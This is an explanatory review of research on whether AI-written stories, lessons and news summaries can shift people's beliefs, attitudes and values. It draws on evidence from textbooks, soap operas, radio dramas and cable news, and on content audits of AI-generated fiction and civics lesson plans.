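# Can AI-generated fiction, textbooks and news shape people's values?

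## What it would take for AI-made culture to change values

AI-generated culture consists of stories, teaching material, news and reference text that AI systems write wholly or largely by themselves. Most of it comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI writing tools, which learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of human writing. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science study how this material affects readers. They also study how people influence the models by writing the text they learn from, rating their answers and typing the instructions.

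A reader might ask a chatbot for a short history of the Seattle General Strike, in which 65,000 workers stopped work in February 1919, and get an accurate account. Afterwards, the reader might find strikes slightly more appropriate than someone who read Wikipedia's summary does. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Showing that the chatbot changed the reader's values would take much more evidence than the reader's answer to one question about strikes.

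### Beliefs, attitudes, norms and values

The reader may have gained only a factual belief, such as how many people walked out. Someone who always approved of orderly strikes will give a more favourable answer after learning that this one was orderly, without having changed in any deeper way.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular issue, group or policy, such as the view that strikes are an acceptable way to settle a pay dispute. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* uses the example of views on whether state welfare provision is too high or too low.

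A perceived norm is what a person thinks others in the community do or approve of, such as the belief that most people in town would back a strike. These perceptions guide behaviour even though they rarely match what others actually do, according to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016). People form them from individuals' behaviour, summaries about a group and signals from institutions. A history that describes a whole city rallying behind its strikers could therefore change what readers think other people do or approve of without changing their own view of strikes.

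A value is a lasting view of what matters or how one should live, such as equality or respect for tradition. It is broader than an opinion on one issue. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) sorts personal values into ten broad kinds, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, an act that expresses independence often goes against conformity. Nearly everyone cares about most of the ten to some degree, but people differ in which they put first when two conflict.

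This gives a fairly strict test of whether the strike reader's values have changed. The shift should show up on matters other than strikes, such as obedience to a boss or inherited wealth. It should also raise one value relative to others and still be there weeks later. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) traces values to inborn needs and temperament, which limit what a society can pass on, and to experiences such as schooling, occupation, emigration and relations with parents. Reading a one-page history is a small experience compared with emigrating, but it is much less obvious that years of reading such pages would still be small.

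### How researchers measure them

In the older Schwartz questionnaire, people rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. A later one, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, is easier to answer. Respondents read a one- or two-sentence description of a person, for instance someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale. The word "value" is never used. Some people rate everything as important and others almost nothing, so researchers correct for each person's average answer to find that person's order of priorities.

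Moral foundations questionnaires measure which moral concerns a person endorses. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, presents the second version, which they developed with data from 25 populations. Its 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One equality statement is that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income, and one proportionality statement is that workers who put in more effort should get bigger raises. Atari and colleagues treat equality and proportionality as separate concerns, and a person can hold both.

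The World Values Survey, a long-running study of many countries, includes questions about how important family, work and religion are in people's lives and which qualities children should learn at home. It also covers attitudes, such as confidence in labor unions, and behaviour, such as whether people have joined a strike, might join one or never would. A survey like this can show that a country's priorities have changed between waves, but it cannot by itself show what caused the change.

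Experiments on AI text mostly use issue scales, which ask a few questions about the topic of the text and score the answers from one end of a political spectrum to the other. These scales measure attitudes rather than values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) likewise observes that earlier work looked mainly at what people think, say or produce on a particular issue. Schwartz attributes a similar habit in survey research to the lack of a full theory of values and of a questionnaire based on one. Researchers probably also use issue questions for practical reasons, since the questions are short and closely related to the text, and the answers to them are the most likely to change within one sitting.

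Inferring values from attitudes is "hazardous", according to Schwartz, because several values can lie behind the same answer. In the strike case, one reader may approve of the strikers because incomes should be more equal, another because hard work deserves better pay, and a third because the strikers stood by one another, yet all three give the same answer. Answers to attitude questions also depend on circumstances. One widely used short scale sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by asking which national goals they put first. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially, and the direction depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time.

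A few recent experiments measure values directly, but they test conversation with a chatbot rather than reading. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, with 200 US participants, found a temporary shift in priorities toward "personal focus", Schwartz's grouping of the values that serve a person's own interests. Its control group also read AI-written considerations but could not reply to them, so the difference between the groups comes from the exchange, which a reader of a novel or a news summary does not have. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a lasting change. Whether the change lasts matters because even asking people to reflect on their values can change their answers. A questionnaire taken right after a conversation may measure which values are on a person's mind, while their underlying priorities stay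 the same.

### How to read an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert their results to a common unit. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{s}$$

Here the two $\bar{X}$ terms are the group averages and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average. In the history experiment, readers of the chatbot's default accounts averaged 3.57 on a five-point opinion scale, and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. That difference of 0.1 points corresponds to a d of 0.14.

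Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a more intuitive reading, the chance that a randomly chosen person from one group scores above a randomly chosen person from the other. If scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, that chance is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The square root of two appears because the gap between two random people varies more than either person's score does.

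| Cohen's d | Chance that a treated person scores above an untreated one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 71% |

With a d of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the text would score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 54% of the time, rather than 50%. This does not mean that the text persuaded 54% of readers, or even 4%, because the same d can arise when everyone moves a little or when a few people move a lot. It is also worth checking what "untreated" means in each study, since in the history experiment the untreated group read Wikipedia.

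Textbooks often call an effect size (d) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens points out that these labels are arbitrary and that small effects can have large consequences, such as when an intervention reliably reduces suicide rates with a d of 0.1. The consequences of a change in opinion depend on how many people the text reaches and how long the effect lasts.

Small effects also take large experiments to detect, so a study that finds no change in values may just have been too small. To have an 80% chance of finding a d of 0.14, a two-group experiment needs about 800 people in each group. Experiments on values need more, because answers about a single value are noisy. When students answered the portrait questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. At a reliability of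 0.6 (where 1 would mean no noise), the experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group.

### The chain from a text to a society

Suppose that the strike reader's shift is real. For AI-generated culture to change what a society values, five things have to hold:

1. The content leans some way. Accounts of strikes from chatbots would have to differ consistently from the accounts people would otherwise read.
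2. People meet it. A slanted history that nobody opens changes nothing.
3. It moves them, compared with similar people who read something else.
4. The movement lasts beyond the questionnaire that follows the reading.
5. It spreads or feeds back. Readers repeat the view to others, or their own writing and ratings carry it into later AI systems.

Studies nearly always test one of these at a time. For example, an audit of a thousand AI-written stories provides evidence about the first but not the third. Experiments that pay people to read a text test the third, but they skip the second.

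The effects at each link also have to be multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in ten reads such histories, each reader moves by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and a third of that shift remains after a month. Average opinion in the whole population would then move by about 0.003 of a point, too little for anyone to notice. The total could grow if people read slanted material every day and the effects add up, or if readers pass the view on. It could also grow if the same few models write a large share of what people read, because their slants would then point the same way, whereas the slants of many separate human authors partly cancel out. Each of these possibilities needs to be tested separately, since a large effect in a single sitting doesn't establish any of them.

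### Why a model's text might lean

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next and adding one. Those estimates depend on the training data, post-training and the prompt. The training data, mostly human writing, supplies facts, phrases and story patterns, so if historians tend to write warmly about strikers, a model probably will too. In post-training, developers use ratings, examples and written principles to make some kinds of answer more likely. The prompt includes the user's request and often instructions from the operator (the company running the service) that the user never sees. A latent bias is a slant that nobody asked for in the prompt, and Shu and colleagues note that it can enter at several stages of training. A prompted bias is one that a user or operator told the model to adopt. Small choices in the operator's instructions can matter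 a lot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traced a pro-life slant in text from Grok, xAI's chatbot, to one written guideline, without which the slant was no longer statistically significant.

### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest account of how AI-generated text could alter a culture. It defines culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect their behaviour. On this view, culture evolves through three processes. A population has different stories, practices and ideas (variation), people pass them on to one another, often with losses (transmission), and people adopt some of them more than others (selection). The printing press mainly changed transmission. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines change all three processes at once. They call the result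 "machine culture", meaning culture that machines mediate or generate.

| | Machines create | Machines pass on | Machines select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A model writes a fable that crosses a folk tale with a courtroom drama | A chatbot retells an old epic to a child | A bookshop's recommender puts one novel at the top of the page |
| Teaching | A model invents a classroom debate about a strike | A chatbot explains a textbook chapter to a pupil | A search tool ranks one lesson plan above the rest |
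| News | A model drafts a report on a council meeting from the minutes | A browser condenses an article into a short summary | A feed places one story above another |

Passing something on usually changes it. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser now summarise news articles on the page. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 of these summaries and treats the browsers as a new layer between newspaper and reader, because they rewrite the source as well as deliver it. Rewriting can add a slant or, as the study's title suggests, reduce one.

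People, in turn, choose among AI systems, and human raters choose among a model's answers during post-training. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the chosen systems then talk with people at scale, which creates a feedback loop.

Researchers disagree about how much novelty machines bring to culture. Brinkmann and colleagues' most striking example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that hardly any human would have played. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, then rose suddenly after that match. But AlphaGo learned largely by playing against itself, whereas language models, as Brinkmann and colleagues point out, mainly learn to reproduce what people have already written. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises the position of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans,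 who go further and argue that large models are like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which reorganise human culture and lose some of its detail. If they are right, AI-written stories and lessons are more likely to change the mix of existing values, making some more prominent and leaving others out, than to introduce new ones.

*Machine culture* offers a framework and presents its list of possible effects as tentative conjectures. One part of it has some laboratory support. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) set up 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of them, three members of the first generation were machines. Strategies that the machines discovered could survive in later generations, which had no machines, if people seldom found them unaided but could easily learn and teach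 them. But these were strategies for solving problems, where a better method earns a better result. Readers have no comparable measure for deciding whether to put equality above tradition, so a value favoured in AI-generated text would have to persist for some other reason, such as repetition, the standing of its source or the belief that everyone else already holds it.

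## What stories, schoolbooks and news made by people do to values

Television, radio dramas and state textbooks have reached millions of people for years at a time, which AI-written stories and lessons have only begun to do. Studies of these older media are therefore the best guide to how much AI-generated culture might change people's values. They also show how hard it is to tell whether a text shaped its audience's values or attracted people who already held those values.

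That difficulty is clearest in cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner began to develop in the late 1960s. Gerbner argued that television repeats the same few kinds of story, and that years of viewing shift a person's picture of the world toward the one on the screen. Violent crime is far more common in television drama than in most neighbourhoods, so heavy viewers should overestimate their own risk of becoming a victim and trust strangers less. Researchers test the theory by asking people how much they watch and how dangerous they think the world is. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the average correlation is about 0.1, which means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

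Even this small correlation may not be an effect of television, because people choose how much they watch. Someone who already fears the street may stay in and watch television, and someone in a high-crime area has good reason both to be afraid and to stay in. In Toronto in 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared once they took account of crime in each person's neighbourhood. Gerbner's side replies that the correlation could also understate television's effect. If nearly everyone grows up with television, light viewers pick up much of the same picture from other people, and comparing them with heavy viewers misses whatever the two groups share. To settle this, researchers need to compare people who got different material for reasons unrelated to their own tastes.

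### Schoolbooks

Pupils rarely choose their textbooks, and in China the version they got depended on their province and the year they started high school. Between 2004 and 2010 nearly all the provinces switched, a few at a time, to a new high-school politics course that the government had designed to shape students' political views. Pupils who started just before their province switched used the old books for three years, while those who started a year later used entirely different ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this accident of timing to compare nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces. They modelled the answer of student $i$, who started high school in year $c$ in province $p$, as

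$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta \, \text{NewCurriculum}_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp}$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the new books, $\gamma_c$ captures what is typical of a year group across the country and $\delta_p$ what is typical of a province, and $\varepsilon_{icp}$ is individual variation. A rich province or an unusually trusting year group therefore cannot be mistaken for an effect of the books, though a local event could be if, and only if, it affected one year group much more than the next.

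The new textbooks moved students' answers on government, political institutions and the economy by around 10–20% of a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.1 to 0.2). Students who had used them trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and of free markets, as the government had intended.

The government also wanted students to feel part of one multi-ethnic nation and to care more about the environment. But their sense of national and ethnic identity shifted too little in the intended direction to distinguish from chance, and their support for environmental protection fell, if anything. Students with the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but they were not significantly more active in politics.

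Cantoni and colleagues also asked students how much they trusted banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general, and the new textbooks made almost no difference to their answers. If the books had changed students' values, the change should have shown up outside the subject of the lessons. The course seems instead to have changed students' attitudes toward the Chinese state, and some of that change may be in factual beliefs. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one knew more about which offices Chinese citizens vote for.

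The main doubts are about which students answered and how frankly. Only 18.6% of the students invited by email took part, all of them at one elite university. This would bias the result only if the new books changed who replied, and response rates under the two curricula differed by less than two percentage points. When the team later approached 446 non-respondents in their dormitories, 78% filled in a paper version, and the effects were in the same direction as before in 8 of 12 categories. Students might also have learned what is safe to say without changing their minds. But not all of them gave flattering answers, as 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale.

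These shifts also lasted. The differences were about as large among students who answered years after finishing the course as among recent school-leavers. Readers of the chatbot's strike histories shifted by a similar amount, but that was measured within a single sitting.

Measuring what a textbook contains is much easier than measuring how it affects students. In *Separation of Church and State Curricula*, Adukia and Harrison (2026) examined 261 American third- and fifth-grade textbooks in reading, science and social studies, used between 1980 and 2022. Some came from public schools in Texas and California, and the rest from three conservative Christian publishers that supply private schools and homeschooling families. The researchers used a language model to list the values on each page and checked its labels against those of human readers.

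| Share of pages with | Texas | California | Religious publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character values (such as caring or responsibility), reading books | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| Religious values, reading books | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Religious values, science books | about 0% | about 0% | 2.1% |
| Religious values, social studies books | 2.9% | 5.6% | 15.9% |

Schoolbooks in Texas and California are very similar, despite the states' reputation as political opposites. Adukia and Harrison attribute this to the big publishers, which serve a national market and find it expensive to make a different book for each state. When one state revises its standards, the change tends to reach pupils elsewhere too. A few producers can therefore give children in very different places much the same values without anyone planning it.

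None of this shows that a pupil who reads more about caring becomes more caring. Comparing pupils would not help much, because many families choose religious schools because of values they already hold. Adukia and Harrison cite other research on effects, including a finding that ending compulsory religious education can make people less religious as adults. Religiosity is closer to a lasting value than anything that changed in the Chinese survey.

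### Fiction

In Brazil, the network Rede Globo had a near monopoly on producing soap operas, or novelas, and its signal reached different parts of the country in different years. In 115 of its novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, while the average Brazilian woman in 1970 could expect to have nearly six. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women had fewer children once the signal reached their area. A woman's chance of giving birth in any one year fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, which is roughly the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. This effect accounts for about 7% of the overall decline in Brazilian fertility.

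The details suggest that the stories helped lower births, beyond any effect of television giving people something else to do in the evening. The drop in births was larger for women close in age to that year's main female characters, and in years after novelas about people rising in society. The economist Timothy Taylor picks out the babies' names as the most striking evidence (*Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates*, Conversable Economist, 2012). Where the signal reached, there was a 33% chance that an area's 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. In the working-paper version, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) also found no significant effect on births from the arrival of a rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American imports.

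Globo may still have expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. The working paper reports no fall in births before the signal arrived, and notes that governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that licences followed birth trends. A dispute about the American reality show *16 and Pregnant* shows why such checks matter. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine had concluded that the show reduced teenage births, because births fell faster where more people watched MTV, its channel. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner then applied the same method as if the show had started in 2005, 2006 or 2007, before it existed, and still found an "effect". IZA, a labour economics institute, presents this as a sign that births in the regions with more MTV viewers were already following a different trend. In their reply, Kearney and Levine stand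 by the result and point out that their critics could reproduce it. The two sides disagree about whether births in regions with more and fewer MTV viewers would have moved in parallel without the show, which nobody can observe directly.

Births are also behaviour, and the Brazilian census did not record attitudes. Some women may have come to want fewer children, while others may have wanted few all along and only then seen this as normal, and both changes would produce the same birth figures.

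A trial in Rwanda distinguished between these possibilities more directly. Ten years after the 1994 genocide, a non-governmental organisation produced a radio drama about two communities that come into conflict, with messages about prejudice, violence and trauma. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, paired 12 communities and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear the drama and the other to hear a soap opera about health. About 40 people in each community, 480 in all, met monthly for a year to hear that month's four episodes.

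The drama did not move listeners toward any of the beliefs it was meant to teach, such as the idea that mass violence builds up gradually. Two beliefs moved significantly in the wrong direction. Its listeners were less likely to think that traumatised people can recover, and in group discussions they more often blamed violence on "evil people". But what Paluck counts as social norms also changed clearly, and mostly as intended. Listeners were more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to tell their children to marry within their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice would have had about a 40% chance after a year of the drama.

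Behaviour changed too. At the end, each community received a stereo and had to decide how to share it, without knowing that researchers were taking notes. The first proposal was usually to hand it to a local official. One person objected to the first proposal across the six communities that had heard the health programme, compared with seven objections across the six that had heard the drama.

The conclusion that norms changed and beliefs did not is a little too neat. Several of the norm questions were about the listener's own views, such as whether it is naive to trust people. Answers to the most direct question about others, whether there is mistrust in the community, did not change. The group discussions are better evidence that norms changed, because people who had heard the drama described intermarriage as setting an example for others more often than people who had not (27% of comments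 against 5.7%). The exact numbers should be read with some caution, because the study covered only 12 communities and researchers sat in on every session.

Paluck suggests that listeners kept their beliefs because they had lived through what the drama described. The programme taught that violence builds up gradually, but many listeners protested that the killing had come as a surprise. People read a story more critically when it overlaps with their own lives, so fiction may have more influence on beliefs about unfamiliar things.

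A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard is the usual reference for the average effect of a story. It pools experiments that compared people who were exposed to a persuasive story with people who were not. The average correlations were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five studies. The correlation for attitudes is equivalent to a d of about 0.39, which means that a random person exposed to the story would agree with its view more than a random person who was not about 61% of the time. This effect is at least twice that of three years of Chinese politics lessons. But most such experiments measure people's views soon after the story and on its own subject, where a change is most likely.

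### News

Fox News, a conservative American channel, launched in 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared votes in 9,256 towns and found that between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel.

This looks tiny, but most people in those towns did not watch Fox. Economists allow for this with the persuasion rate, the share of people who did not already hold a view and took it up because they met the message:

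$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

The first fraction divides the difference in opinion between places with the message ($T$) and without it ($C$) by the difference in how many people met it. The second adjusts for the share $y_0$ who would have held the view anyway. Every pupil in a Chinese classroom gets the textbook, so $e_T - e_C$ is close to 1. If 60% of students would have trusted officials anyway and 63.2% do so with the new book, the persuasion rate is 0.032 divided by 0.4, or 8%. Cantoni and colleagues compared their own result with those of earlier studies:

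| Medium | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Fox News | about 3–8% |
| Serbian radio heard in Croatia | 4–5% |
| Independent Russian television, votes for the opposition parties it backed | 8% |
| New Chinese politics textbooks, median question | 8% |

The textbook rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of their questions. The Fox figure is rough because it depends on who counts as a viewer, and DellaVigna and Kaplan's published range is 3% to 28%. Cable companies did not choose towns at random, although the two economists found the choice largely haphazard after accounting for differences between the towns. A vote can also change because of one candidate or issue without a change in the voter's values.

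In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid some Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel with very different coverage. Lempinen (2022) describes the design in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. The 763 participants were mostly strong conservatives who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did. For nearly four weeks in September 2020, this group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

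The viewers who switched channels remained firmly conservative, but became more supportive of voting by mail, more critical of Donald Trump and more concerned about the threat of Covid. They were also more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. Broockman and Kalla attribute the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each channel leaves out facts that look bad for its side, so people who switch learn things they had not heard. Columbia Journalism Review reports no shift in the viewers' party identification or in their attitudes on race, climate change and policing. The changes were mostly in views about current events rather than longer-standing views.

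Two months after the payments stopped, nearly all of the change had gone. The effect may have worn off by itself, or it may have faded because the participants had gone back to Fox. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel keeps renewing its viewers' opinions. If so, a steady supply of slanted material can maintain a view for as long as it continues. The trial does not show which explanation is right. It probably also understates the effect of switching channels completely, because the researchers did not tell the paid group to avoid Fox, and some recorded it to watch later, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. But everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to try another channel, and less open-minded viewers might have changed their views less.

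A longer trial suggests that the result is not limited to the month before an American election. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, had people in Türkiye follow online news from across the political divide for seven months, and found that their ideological views became somewhat more moderate.

### What carries over to AI-made culture

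Much of this influence depends on what the material contains, whoever produced it. An AI summary that leaves out a politician's mistakes withholds the same facts as a television channel that leaves them out. People can also infer what is normal from invented characters, as Brazilian viewers seem to have done when they saw small families on television. A language model can invent such characters as easily as a scriptwriter can. Narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story, may also work in AI fiction, but that needs its own experiments.

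Distrust of the source may protect readers less than one would hope. Chinese students knew that the Communist Party was behind their politics textbook and could find other views online, yet their attitudes changed anyway. Knowing that a machine wrote a lesson might make as little difference. Still, people can be loyal to or suspicious of an author or channel they know. Fox viewers who saw CNN's coverage came to trust Fox less. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for someone reading a news summary with no author and no familiar political side.

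The biggest difference between older media and AI-generated stories may be that older media gave many people the same thing at the same time. A typical novela has 60 to 80 million viewers, so a Brazilian who named a baby after a character could expect the neighbours to recognise the name. Paluck thinks group listening was essential in Rwanda, because people who listen together see how the others react. A story a chatbot writes for one reader has no such audience. Millions of people might get similar stories from the same model without knowing it. Those stories could shift their private attitudes, but would give them little reason to think that everyone else's had shifted too.

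Schools back textbooks with their authority, test students on them and teach from them for years. The Chinese students spent three years on their politics course and had to remember it for the university entrance exam, and hardly anyone reads a chatbot's answer that carefully. Most of those conditions would also apply to an AI tutor that a school assigns for several years, but almost none would apply to a bedtime story that a parent generates once.

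## What values AI-written stories, lessons and news carry

Adukia and Harrison counted the values expressed in schoolbooks, and researchers now do much the same with AI-written text. These content audits test whether the text favors some values over others, the first step in how it could influence a society. They also show how similar AI texts are to one another, and so whether their slants are likely to add up or cancel out.

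### How a content audit works

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a line about a talking animal, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The line gives no hint of the animal's gender. The researchers varied the animal, the destination and the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and ran each combination 50 times. This produced 23,800 stories, enough to show what the models usually write.

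The researchers then sorted the stories by the pronoun used for the animal, so that they could count the stories in each group. They used software to do the sorting and checked its results against 200 stories they had labelled by hand.

The last step was to compare the AI stories with stories written by people. Readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, had earlier completed 1,327 stories from nearly the same line, in which the destination was always the river.

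| Animal's gender | Models, all stories | Models, river stories | People, river stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 40.6% | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| Feminine | 2.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| Neutral pronoun or only the animal's name | 57.2% | 65.6% | 46.7% |

People also favour male animals, so this slant did not originate with the models. But in the river stories, neutral wording mostly replaced female characters. The models' stories had about a fifth fewer male animals than people's stories, and four-fifths fewer female ones. If developers encourage neutral wording to avoid gender stereotypes, as Finkley and colleagues suspect, their efforts have removed most of the female characters.

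Without the human column for comparison, it would be hard to tell how much of this comes from the models, and several of the audits below have no such comparison.

### Fiction

The listener's gender can change a story too. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, had 16 models write short bedtime stories for families from 35 countries. They requested each kind of story for a daughter and for a son, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and kept 62,873 stories. They then used published word lists to count "agency" words, which are about pursuing goals and getting things done, and "communion" words, which are about caring for and connecting with others. Their measure of the difference is

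$$G = \ln\left(\frac{r_{\text{son}}}{r_{\text{daughter}}}\right)$$

where each $r$ is how often that kind of word appears in one group's stories. After adjusting for the model, the country and who was telling the story, $G$ was 0.082 for agency words, which means that they were about 8.5% more common in stories for sons ($e^{0.082} \approx 1.085$). Communion words were 6.7% less common in stories for sons.

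In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between agency and communion words shifted toward agency in stories for sons, although in one model the shift could be chance. Some models mainly added agency words, while others mainly used fewer communion words. The difference is small, at roughly one extra agency word every two or three stories. When three reviewers judged 50 pairs of stories, their ratings of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but their ratings of agency hardly matched the agency counts (0.25). The audit is therefore good evidence that the vocabulary differs, but weaker evidence that heroes in sons' stories do more. It has no human-written stories for comparison, so it cannot show whether stories by parents or children's authors would differ less.

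The slant is easier to see in plots. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. In most of them, someone who lives in a small town or has just come home from the big city finds that the community has lost touch with its past, and restores the connection by organising an event such as a festival. The scenery changes with the country, from fjords to olive trees. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines".

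In Schwartz's terms, these plots put tradition, security and benevolence ahead of achievement and self-direction. Norway's best-known folk tales do the opposite. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

The stories also soften conflict. In the Palestinian stories, soldiers sometimes appear, but the villagers respond with murals, festivals and newly planted olive trees. In the Israeli stories, the opponent is more often a property developer or a few masked vandals, and friendship between neighbours wins people over. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that this blandness comes partly from averaging over a lot of text and partly from AI developers' filtering and later training.

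The sameness may not be unique to AI. Rettberg and Wigers did not collect human stories written to the same prompt, and they point out that some human fiction is just as uniform. In a New York Times analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American television brand, 40% had a heroine returning to her small hometown. The prompt may also be partly responsible, as Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge. Asking for a "Norwegian story" probably invites heritage and folklore. The two researchers read the stories from only four countries closely and relied on samples and word counts for the others.

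Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had a better human comparison. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each into 14 languages. Three people read each version and wrote down the moral, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country. Software then turned every moral into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared each pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

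$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Two morals with a score near 1 have almost the same meaning, and two with a score near 0 have little in common.

Morals from the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were closer to a typical person's moral than two people's morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. GPT-4o's moral for one novel included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

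Wu and Piper call this cultural flattening, but their human data suggest a slightly different reading. Pairs of people who shared a language agreed barely more than pairs who did not (about 0.43 versus 0.42), so most of the human variety came from differences between individuals rather than between cultures. Asking one model in 14 languages is perhaps more like asking one person 14 times than asking 14 people.

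They also used GPT-4o and Gemini to label each moral with Schwartz's ten values. The models' morals overstated values that were common in people's morals, such as security and benevolence, and understated rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. The models' morals also expressed values more openly. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 36% of the human morals, but in only 3% of the AI-written ones. Gemini assigned values much more often overall, but its labels showed the same gap.

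Wu and Piper collected more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, and readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country. Brinkmann and colleagues' idea of selection applies here. If readers consistently choose the smoother and more widely shared lesson, it will spread without anyone trying to promote it.

### Lessons and encyclopedias

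A civics lesson carries values in its tasks as well as its facts. Pupils who memorise the three branches of government practise a different kind of citizenship from pupils who argue a case before a mock court. For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for lesson plans on each of the 53 topics in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics course. They based their prompts on what ten local history teachers said they would type. In August 2024 they collected 310 plans containing 2,230 activities and coded each activity in two ways.

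One scheme was Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks tasks by the thinking they require, from remembering facts up to creating something new. Pupils only had to remember facts in 45% of the activities, and 90% of the activities fell in the lower half of the scale. Prompting the chatbots for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. Gemini's lessons included more demanding work than those from the other two chatbots, but about half of it was in optional extension activities.

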